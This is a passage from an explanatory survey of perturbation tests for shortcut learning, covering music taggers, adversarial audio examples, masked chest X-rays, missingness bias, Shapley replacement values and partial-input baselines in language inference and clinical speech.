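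Gouyon and colleagues reason that the transformations change neither the system nor whether a recording contains singing, so the system's true ability stays the same. If its score can still fall to chance or become nearly perfect, the score is not a valid indicator of that ability.

### The experiment with vocals

Gouyon and colleagues chose the tag "vocals" because it is more objective than a genre or a mood. They checked the labels by listening, and no artist appeared in both the training and the test recordings. Their three systems work differently:

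- SVMBFFs summarises each recording by the averages and variability of 17 simple sound measurements, then applies a linear classifier.
- VQMM turns the recording into a sequence of codes and checks whether the sequence is more probable under a model of music with vocals or one of music without.
- SRCAM represents the recording as a combination of a few training examples and uses their tags.

To transform the sound, they split it into 96 frequency bands, turned down a random selection and recombined all the bands. They reduced each selected band by at most 20 decibels, which leaves at least a tenth of its amplitude. The result resembles a recording played through an equaliser with some sliders lowered.

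The table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of recordings given a tag that deserve it) and recall (the share of recordings deserving a tag that are given it). A perfect score is 1. The ranges cover all three systems, and the last column averages the scores for the two tags.

| Dataset | Recordings with / without vocals | "Vocals" before | "Non-vocals" before | Average after inflation |
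|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL500 | 444 / 58 | 0.95 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.95–1.00 |
| MagTag5k | 1,626 / 723 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.89–0.99 |
| MSD24k | 1,146 / 531 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.93–0.99 |

Deflation brought the scores of all three systems down to levels consistent with guessing. Both procedures needed only a few rounds.

Gouyon and colleagues also tried to reverse the ranking of each pair of systems. To favour the first system, they set aside the recordings that only it tagged correctly and transformed the rest until it was significantly better. Then they did the same for the second. In all 48 comparisons, they could make whichever system they chose perform better.

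### Checking the two conditions

To check the first condition, Gouyon and colleagues ran an online listening test, which 152 people completed. Each person heard 32 clips of 30 seconds, half of them originals and half transformed versions of the same music, and said whether each contained a singing voice. Listeners were right 98.1% of the time, and the transformation had no significant effect (p = 0.56). Half of the participants heard the transformed clips first, so remembering the originals can't explain the result. The test covered only 16 transformed clips, but with accuracy this high, the filters probably didn't hide the voice often.

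To measure covariate shift, they drew 100,000 short frames of sound from the training recordings and 100,000 from the test recordings, then trained linear classifiers to tell the two sets apart. If the classifiers do badly, the two sets are similar. The measure runs from 0, when the classifiers can't distinguish the sets, to 2, when they always can. The table gives upper bounds on this measure, and these are above zero even for very similar sets.

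| Dataset | Test recordings unchanged (two trials) | After inflation | After deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL500 | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| MagTag5k | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MSD24k | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Gouyon and colleagues conclude that the transformations made little difference. This holds for five of the six values, but deflating MSD24k raised the bound well above those from both trials with unchanged recordings. The check also has limited power. The linear classifiers are weak, as Gouyon and colleagues acknowledge, and use only single frames, whereas the tagging systems use information from much longer stretches. Inflation alters only recordings that the system initially got wrong, so the many unaltered recordings could mask a shift in the few altered ones. The evidence for familiarity is therefore weaker than the evidence from the listeners.

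### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have found such examples for many neural networks, including accurate ones. Deflation is harder to interpret because it also searches for alterations that cause errors.

Kereliuk and colleagues compare the two methods. A tester finds irrelevant transformations by trying random filters, and needs only the system's answers. The researchers' own adversary uses the network's internal parameters to calculate which small change to the sound will raise the score for a chosen label. On a dataset of Latin music, it cut one network's accuracy from 63% to 3%, with changes that had on average about a six-thousandth of the music's energy. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole input, was more resistant.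 Its accuracy fell from 63% to 21%, and the changes had about a ninth of the music's energy. Training on adversarial examples gave little or no protection.

Searching through many filters can make a system look much more fragile than it usually is. Suppose each random filter has a 20% chance of changing the system's answer on a recording, independently of earlier filters. One filter would change the answer on about 20% of recordings, but after ten filters, the answer would have changed at least once on $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of them. In deflation and inflation, the tester keeps the changes that move the score in the desired direction, so the final score depends on the number of attempts as well as the system's sensitivity.

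Gouyon and colleagues reply that they are testing whether the original evaluation validly indicates what the system has learned, whereas a robustness test measures how performance changes under a new condition. They add that robustness tests make conditions harder and are expected to lower scores, while their own transformations can also make scores nearly perfect.

The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second adds less than it seems. With only two possible tags, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a system sensitive enough for its score to be deflated can usually have its score inflated too. The tester also chose the altered test sets by looking at the system's answers, so the altered scores don't show that the original score was a bad estimate of accuracy on similar recordings. Gouyon and colleagues accept a similar limit, saying their method examines what the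 systems have learned, not how they perform in the real world.

The experiment shows that the systems did not get their original scores by recognising singing as people do, since people were right about 98% of the time with or without the filters. Gouyon and colleagues think the systems probably learned some unidentified property that goes with singing in these datasets. Loudness would be such a property if every recording with vocals were loud and every other one quiet.

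Another explanation is that a system does respond to the voice, but depends on certain frequencies in it. The filters alter the whole recording, including the voice, so such a system could fail when those frequencies became quieter. That would be a poor way of detecting singing, but not a shortcut. Random equalisation can't separate the two explanations because it changes many features at once.

### Finding the cue

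Later experiments narrowed down the cue by changing one property at a time. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, examined a system that sorts ballroom music into seven rhythms, such as waltz and tango. It classified 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. Sturm changed the pitch and speed of the recordings separately. Pitch shifts of up to 16% had little effect, but speed changes of at most 6%, chosen separately for each recording, could raise the accuracy to 100% or lower it to chance. Speeding up the cha-cha-cha recordings by an average of 3.7 beats per minute made the system label most of them "tango".

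This was still a search, but the contrast between pitch and speed shows that the cue involves timing. Tempo is an obvious candidate, because the recordings came from a website that sold music for dance competitions, whose rules prescribe a tempo for each dance. Sturm then played the system artificial recordings of evenly spaced bursts of noise, and it confidently assigned labels to those within certain ranges of speed. Stressing every third burst, which imitates the metre of a waltz, did not make the system clearly favour "waltz". Sturm does not claim that tempo alone is the cue, but the results are hard to reconcile with a system that recognises characteristic rhythms.

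A tester can also avoid the search. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, trained seven simpler classifiers on the same dataset, then stretched all the test recordings by the same amount and measured accuracy at each amount. Accuracy varied with the amount of stretching, so the classifiers relied at least partly on tempo. They did not choose the changes by looking at the answers, so this result doesn't have deflation's selection problem. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, similarly used pitch shifts to test whether a genre classifier depends on the exact pitch the musicians tuned their instruments to.

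The irrelevance assumption is especially safe when people cannot perceive the feature. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) studied genre classifiers that did well on GTZAN. They found that the classifiers' input included frequencies below 20 hertz, which people cannot hear. They then trained a simpler classifier on different parts of the input to see which parts were informative. When they weakened the sound below 20 hertz in the test recordings, the original classifiers got fewer labels right. Listeners can't use such sound to recognise a genre, so it is clearly a spurious feature.

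In the later procedure of Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues, the tester starts with a list of suspected features and designs a separate intervention for each. The tester also compares the joint effect of two interventions with the sum of their separate effects. If the joint effect is smaller, the two features overlap in the information they provide. Some features can't be changed by altering the sound. To test whether a system depends on recognising the artists, for instance, the tester has to choose different recordings.

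### Metamorphic relations and CheckList

Software engineers have used a similar idea since the late 1990s to test programs whose correct output they don't know. They may still know how two outputs should be related. For example, the sine of $x$ must equal the sine of $\pi-x$, so a tester can check a sine function without knowing either value. Similarly, adding a required word to a search query should never increase the number of matching documents. Such a rule is called a *metamorphic relation*, and checking programs against these rules is called *metamorphic testing*.

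If the relation is correct, a single violation proves that the program has a fault but does not show where. Passing is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, since a function that always returned zero would satisfy the rule about sines.

CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues' 2020 toolkit, brought metamorphic testing to language models in a form that was easy to reuse. Its invariance and directional expectation tests are both metamorphic relations. It adds a third type, the *minimum functionality test*, a small set of simple examples with known answers, similar to a unit test in software. The tester arranges all three types in a grid, with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each type of test. Fill-in-the-blank templates can generate many examples for each cell.

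For language, a relation usually holds for most inputs but not all, so one failure proves little and the tester reports a failure rate. If the tester writes the edits before seeing the model's answers, that rate measures how often those edits cause failures. Deflation can't provide this rate because it keeps trying until it succeeds, but a fixed suite covers only the changes its writers thought of.

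In 2025 and 2026, researchers were applying the same relations to inputs much larger than a sentence. *Test It Before You Trust It* applies them to prompts that contain examples of the task, and other test suites reword benchmark questions or edit the silences in speech recordings. The 2026 tests of gene-expression agents and AI-generated image detectors use directional relations, in which researchers predict which way an edit should move the output.

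## Masking part of the input

The tester covers part of an input and runs an already trained model on it again. Unlike random equalisation, which alters a whole recording, a mask alters only one region, so a changed prediction points to that region.

The tester can cover a suspected cue, such as the lake behind a gull, and check that the prediction stays the same. Pfungst did this when he used blinders to keep the horse from seeing the questioner, whom it should not have needed to see. The tester can instead cover the evidence that should decide the answer, such as the gull itself, and check that accuracy falls to chance. This second test requires knowing where the legitimate evidence is, but not what the shortcut might be.

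### X-rays with the lungs covered

Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, trained six networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using a dataset whose positive and negative images came from different sources. The 184 COVID images came from websites, publications and users' submissions, and the 5,000 negative images came from one Californian hospital. The negative images were at most 500 pixels on a side, but the COVID images were up to 3,500. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

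Haynes and colleagues put a black box over the lungs in the test images. Any box removes information, so they also made a control set with a box in a random place. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random COVID image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The last column gives the range of AUCs on three other datasets, without boxes.

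| Network | Random box | Lungs covered | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet, designed for COVID | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Deep-COVID, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.61–0.68 |
| DenseNet, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.57–0.72 |
| DenseNet, first trained on chest X-rays | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.67–0.76 |
| DenseNet, first trained on chest X-rays and over 3,000 COVID images | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.77–0.83 |
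| Small network with four convolutional layers | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.51–0.61 |

Four of the networks still separated the classes fairly well with the lungs covered, and these four did worst on the other datasets. Haynes and colleagues conclude that they had learned shortcuts, which is convincing because the two tests agree. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much a network relies on shortcuts. DarkCovidNet lost more than Deep-COVID when the box moved to the lungs, yet it did worse on the other datasets. The network that fell to 0.453 had little room to drop, because it scored only 0.597 with the random box. The remaining accuracy is more informative, but it shows only that a network can use something outside the lungs. The network might still use the lungs when they are visible.

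### Evidence outside the mask

Covering the lungs works as a test for shortcuts only if it removes all the legitimate evidence. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) examined this problem using PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained networks on whole images to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Then they covered either the lungs or everything except the lungs.

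For all five conditions, the networks performed better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask over the lungs, performance on most conditions dropped most sharply only after the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

Some of this may be legitimate, because a mask that follows the lungs leaves the heart visible between them, and fluid can collect just outside the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used rectangular masks, which cover more of the surroundings, and asked a radiology resident to read 75 images with various masks. The images without the lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This supports the view that the networks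 used something a doctor would not. However, the resident also found whole images difficult, partly because nobody had said whether the X-rays passed through the patient from the front or the back, so the masks can't account for all 33 misses.

A similar problem arises when networks are trained on masked images. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), the best of six networks was trained on unmasked images. A tight mask around the lungs removed useful information, and a looser one kept some of it. The result doesn't show whether that information was medical evidence near the lungs or shortcuts there.

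A mask's outline can also carry information. Doctors look for glaucoma in photographs of the retina by examining a bright area called the optic disc, but the disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks for only one class, a network trained on the disc alone separated the two classes perfectly. Rectangular masks hide the shape of the covered organ, but they still show its size if the tester fits each rectangle to the organ.

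Even the comparison between "no lungs" and "only lungs" images is complicated, because the "only lungs" images are mostly black. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of masked and whole images on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Images without the lungs scored 0.90 on average, and images with only the lungs scored 0.76. The networks may do badly on the lungs alone partly because so much black is unfamiliar.

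### Why nothing is neutral

A tester who wants to remove part of an image has to put something in its place, because a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel. Black is a popular choice because its value is zero, but networks add constants to their calculations, so a zero in the input can still have an effect. Real objects can also be black, and a black square has edges and corners that the network's filters can detect.

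Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called the distortion that masking causes *missingness bias*. They blacked out small squares in photographs of everyday objects and animals and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With random squares missing, a photograph of a flatworm resembled a crossword grid, and the network labelled it "crossword puzzle".

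With half of each image covered, predictions shifted towards a few wrong labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions also flipped quickly when Jain and colleagues covered the least relevant squares first, so loss of evidence can't be the main reason for the flips. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

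A tester who saw only the flipped predictions might report a shortcut in whatever region the mask covered, and changing the mask's colour can change which region gets reported. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, masks regions of an image in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the top-scoring regions for one colour agreed with those for another barely more than random selections would.

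### Measuring and correcting the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example of the bias. Their classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In a perturbation test, this would be a false alarm caused by a failure of familiarity.

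They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each label before and after masking. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that get label $c$, and $p'_c$ the share of inputs that get it after random masking. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)=\sum_c p'_c\,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

The divergence is zero if the share of inputs given each label stays the same after masking, and it grows as the shares before and after masking move apart. Suppose a classifier labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37.

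Like the accuracy drop, this measure misses changes that cancel out. A positive value also doesn't always indicate a fault, because some random masks hide the tumour, making "healthy" a sensible answer. To address this, Sridhar and colleagues also left uncovered the central patches, where tumours are most likely, but the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its outputs. A classifier with $m$ labels produces $m$ raw scores, $z$, before it turns them into probabilities. MCal replaces them with

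$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where $W$ is an $m\times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose these so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, which means it has no false optima where the search could get stuck. They recommend a separate correction for each share of masked features, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

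In tests on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the divergence more than retraining or changing the architecture did, although those methods take much more work. It also improved LIME's explanations of brain scans, since the regions LIME ranked highest were better at preserving the original prediction on their own. MCal did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. It needs the model's raw scores for many pairs of clean and masked inputs, and some commercial services don't provide those scores. It can also overfit when there are many labels.

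A more basic problem for shortcut tests is that MCal learns to restore the original prediction, whatever the mask covered. If the mask covered a shortcut, the prediction should change, and MCal may partly undo that change. At a given share of masking, the correction depends only on the classifier's scores, not on which region is missing, so a correction that pushes masked scans back towards "tumour" does so even when the mask covers the tumour. A tester should therefore report the uncorrected result too.

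### Other remedies

| Remedy | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or average colour | Fills the gap with less striking content | A blur may leave the cue recognisable, and a flat patch still has edges |
| Inpainting | A generative model paints plausible content into the gap | It may paint the cue back or add a new one |
| Retraining on masked inputs | Makes masks familiar | The tester examines a different model |
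| Dropping patches | The model processes only the patches that remain | Only some architectures allow it |
| MCal | Adjusts the scores afterwards | It may undo a real effect |

Fills that change only the covered pixels can be used with any image classifier, but Sridhar and colleagues found that these fills perform inconsistently. More elaborate fills can add their own artefacts.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they process an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so the tester can delete a patch instead of painting over it. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its prediction even after losing large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Painting patches black loses this advantage. The classifier that missed the visible tumour was a vision transformer tested with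 blacked-out patches.

Built-in support for missing data doesn't always help. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, has such support, but it made the bias worse in two of Sridhar and colleagues' datasets.

The most direct way to make masked inputs in-distribution is to retrain the model on them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches removed at random, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, retraining reduced the divergence to 0.00067 for brain scans but left it at 0.17 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

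Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to test whether explanation methods pick out important features. The researcher removes the supposedly important pixels from the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. This shows whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the task, which is a property of the data.

A model retrained on masked inputs may rely on different features than the original. For example, a bird classifier might rely entirely on a photographer's tag in a dataset where every tagged photograph also shows water. If a tester erases the tags and trains a new classifier, the new one could learn to use the water and be just as accurate. This would correctly show that the tag adds no information beyond the water, but not that the original classifier would fail without the tag. Conversely, a new model trained on only the irrelevant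 part of the input may use features that the original ignores.

### Two cues that always occur together

Filling a gap with realistic content can mislead the tester in a similar way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, demonstrate this with a model simple enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

For example, let $x_1$ be 1 if a photograph shows water and 0 if not, and define $x_2$ the same way for reeds. Half of the photographs show both and half show neither. The model's output depends on the water but not on the reeds.

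Suppose a photograph contains both reeds and water, so the model outputs 1. The tester keeps some features, replaces the others many times and averages the outputs. *Conditional replacement* draws only values that fit the features kept. If the reeds stay, the water must stay too, because the data contain no reeds without water. *Independent replacement* draws values from the whole dataset regardless of which features were kept, so water appears half of the time.

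| Features kept | Average output, conditional | Average output, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |
| Reeds | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A *Shapley value* turns such a table into a credit for each feature. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output and averages over all possible orders. With conditional replacement, the reeds get

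$$\tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac14$$

and the water also gets 1/4. With independent replacement, the reeds get 0 and the water gets 1/2. Only the second result matches what the model does.

A masking test that covers one feature at a time can also fail because the fill restores the feature. If the tester covers the water and fills the gap to match the reeds, the fill puts the water back and the output stays at 1. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model does not use the water, when it uses nothing else. A realistic inpainting tool can likewise restore a lake behind a gull, so the more closely the tool matches the surroundings, the less likely the effectiveness assumption is to hold.

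### The argument over replacement values

Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers a program receives as input. Water and reeds may be linked in the world, but changing one number in the input does not change another. To find out how an input affects the output, the tester should set that input and draw the others from their usual distribution, without adjusting them to match it.

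The argument against independent replacement is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem with artificial data in which unusual examples break a correlation between 20 features. Their detector found all the unusual examples. They knew which five features made an example unusual, so they could check the explanations. With independent replacement, the explanations failed to give these five the most credit in a quarter of the examples when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had more. The replacement itself broke correlations, creating new unusual examples. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

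Frye and colleagues also warn that independent replacement can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but independent replacement now gave sex zero credit. Conditional replacement gave similar credits for both networks.

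Whether the zero is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to know. The second network no longer responds to the entry for sex, so a tester who edits only that entry will correctly find no effect. But the network can infer much the same information from other entries, so the pattern of its decisions hardly changes. Independent credit measures only the network's response to the entry itself, while *conditional* credit also reflects the information about sex carried by other entries.

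The same distinction explains another result from Frye and colleagues, who used survey data to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for every combination of the ten, 1,024 in all, and credited each drug with the accuracy it added. These credits agreed with those from conditional replacement in a single model. So for a very accurate model, conditional replacement has the same limitation as ROAR, because it mainly describes which features in the data predict the label.

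This is a serious limitation when looking for shortcuts. A model that uses only reeds, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every photograph in the dataset, and conditional replacement gives both models identical credits. Their outputs differ only when a photograph shows water without reeds or reeds without water, so a perturbation test has to create such a case to distinguish them.

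Independent replacement can also miss a shortcut. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers built models that relied only on sensitive features, such as race, for realistic inputs. They then altered the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs until Shapley values with independent replacement gave those features no credit. Unlike the census network, these models did use the sensitive features on every real case. A tester who suspects the developer designed the model to pass the test can't rely on unnatural inputs alone.

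Accidental errors are more common. Many analysts measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the examples and recording how much the model's error grows, which is a form of independent replacement. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested this on artificial data in which each of ten features had a known effect. Five of the features had the same true effect, but two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three in random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, but not in linear models.

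To see why, they trained forests on 200 points where only $x_1$ affected the outcome and $x_2$ was strongly correlated with it. The points lay near a diagonal line, so shuffling $x_2$ moved many of them into corners with no training data, where the forest extrapolated from distant points. Its output there also depended on $x_2$, which made the irrelevant feature look important. That result is misleading about how the forest handles typical inputs, but it correctly shows that the forest would use $x_2$ if the correlation broke.

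Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or training a new model without the feature. These methods suit an analyst who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome. A tester who wants to know what an existing model responds to has more reason to use independent replacement, as long as they check that the model behaves sensibly on the altered inputs.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It lets a change in one feature affect the others as it would in the world, so the result depends on what causes what. If water makes reeds grow, adding reeds to a photograph does not add water, and the reeds get no credit, though they would get some if reeds produced water. This comes closest to a counterfactual pair, but the tester has to know the causal relationships.

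Newer methods try to keep the replacements close to real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, predict one feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions. They then convert the results back to the original scale, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals if the correlations have a particular form (a Gaussian copula). But the method measures only what a feature adds to the others. Water and reeds predict each other perfectly, so there are no errors to shuffle, and the test would find no reliance on either.

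## Predicting from a part that should not be enough

A network should not be able to recognise COVID-19 in an X-ray with the lungs covered, so success suggests that it is using a shortcut. A *partial-input test* extends this idea by keeping only material that should not be enough to determine the answer, such as the silences in a speech recording, or a question about a picture without the picture. If accuracy stays above chance, that material contains clues to the answer.

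Suppose each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and $x_2$ should not be enough to predict the answer. The tester can train a new model, $g$, on $x_2$ alone and measure the accuracy of $g(x_2)$. If $g$ succeeds, the data contain a cue in $x_2$ that a model could use. The tester can also measure the accuracy of $f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the original model, trained on whole inputs. This shows how well $f$ can predict without $x_1$. Neither result shows how $f$ reaches its answer when it has both parts.

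Both versions assume that $x_2$ contains too little legitimate evidence to predict the label better than chance, which is the counterpart of the irrelevance assumption. Running $f$ on $x_2$ also makes the familiarity assumption less plausible, because the model may respond to the gap itself, as in missingness bias.

### One sentence out of two

The test became popular in research on natural language inference, where a model labels the relation between a first sentence (the premise) and a second (the hypothesis). To build SNLI, a dataset of more than 550,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not reveal the labels. It got 67.0% right, compared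 with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The cues came from the writers' habits. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For the hypothesis that follows from the caption, the writer made the details vaguer ("at least three people"). For the hypothesis that might be true, the writer added a purpose, saying the woman was providing for her family. For the hypothesis that contradicts the caption, the writer added "not". Other writers contradicted captions by saying that somebody was asleep, which rules out almost any activity.

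Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets, and on six their model did better than always guessing the most common label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. But some of the success on another dataset came from hypotheses that a model can label from knowledge of the world, such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and a similar sentence about a campaign, which is false. The tester therefore has to examine the cue before calling it spurious.

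### Failure does not clear a dataset

If a model trained on the hypotheses alone is no better than chance, the data may still contain a trivial cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together determine the label:

| Code word in premise | With B in hypothesis | With D in hypothesis | With F in hypothesis |
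|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither word alone helps predict the label. A model that gets both sentences can label every pair correctly from the two code words, without understanding either sentence. This is a failure of coverage, much like the one with the classifier that needs two cues together.

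Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A model trained on the hypotheses alone got 70.1% right. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. In one case, adding the word "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. They call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people usually smile at cameras, but a hypothesis-only test would have missed the pattern either way.

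### Success does not show that a full-input model ignores the rest

Gururangan and colleagues also tested models trained on both sentences. They split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap suggests some reliance, but a model that used only the artefacts should have scored much lower than 72.7% on examples where the artefacts fail.

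Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from one sentence, then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

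A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on whole examples from SNLI, got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, so it was clearly using the premise most of the time. But the title's "they don't" is a little too strong, because the model got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

Whether a model trained on full inputs relies on only part of them depends on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by replacing the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, did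 so in only 47% to 82% of cases. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models changed more than 95% of their answers, even though new models trained on only part of the input had also done far better there than always giving the most common answer would. A strong cue in the data therefore did not reliably indicate that full-input models depended on it.

Replacing a sentence with a random one does not always make the pair neutral. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI for this reason. Many of its captions mention "a man", and readers assume that both sentences are about the same man, so unrelated captions can contradict each other. In a check of 50 new pairs, only 70% were neutral. A model that only matches words between the sentences would also pass the test, since random sentences share few words.

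The same caution applies to newer tasks, such as using language models to judge where an AI agent made its mistake. A successful partial-input model shows only that a cue exists, so *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) moves one cue in the record of the agent's actions and leaves the mistake where it was.

### Diagnoses from silence

The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture, and many researchers have used it to train detectors. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only the silences from these recordings, joined together. It got 98.9% of the diagnoses right. After they reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, a new model trained on the silences got 63.1% right. On silences from a Mandarin dataset, accuracy was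 57.3%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' speech, then gave it only the interviewer's speech from each session. It identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the same experiment in Mandarin. This is better evidence about ordinary detectors than the result from silences, because this model was trained on speech. Background noise is the most likely cue, although interviewers may also talk differently to someone with dementia.

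In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for similar problems in five other clinical datasets. They trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on its silences and on the whole recording, with and without noise reduction. The table gives the F-scores, weighted by class size, of the classifiers that use features from the speech model wav2vec 2.0.

| Dataset and task | Speakers | First second | Silence | Full | Silence, denoised | Full, denoised |
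|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

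Before noise reduction, silence in TORGO was slightly more informative than the whole recording, but afterward it was much less informative. This is consistent with a cue in the background noise. But Jouaiti and Ma tested on only about a fifth of the speakers, three people in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL, so the results are unstable. With a different set of features, denoised silence in MDVR-KCL scored 0.87, as high as the full recordings before denoising.

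The depression scores need a baseline, which Jouaiti and Ma don't give. Only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on the whole dataset. The 0.74 for silence is only a little better.

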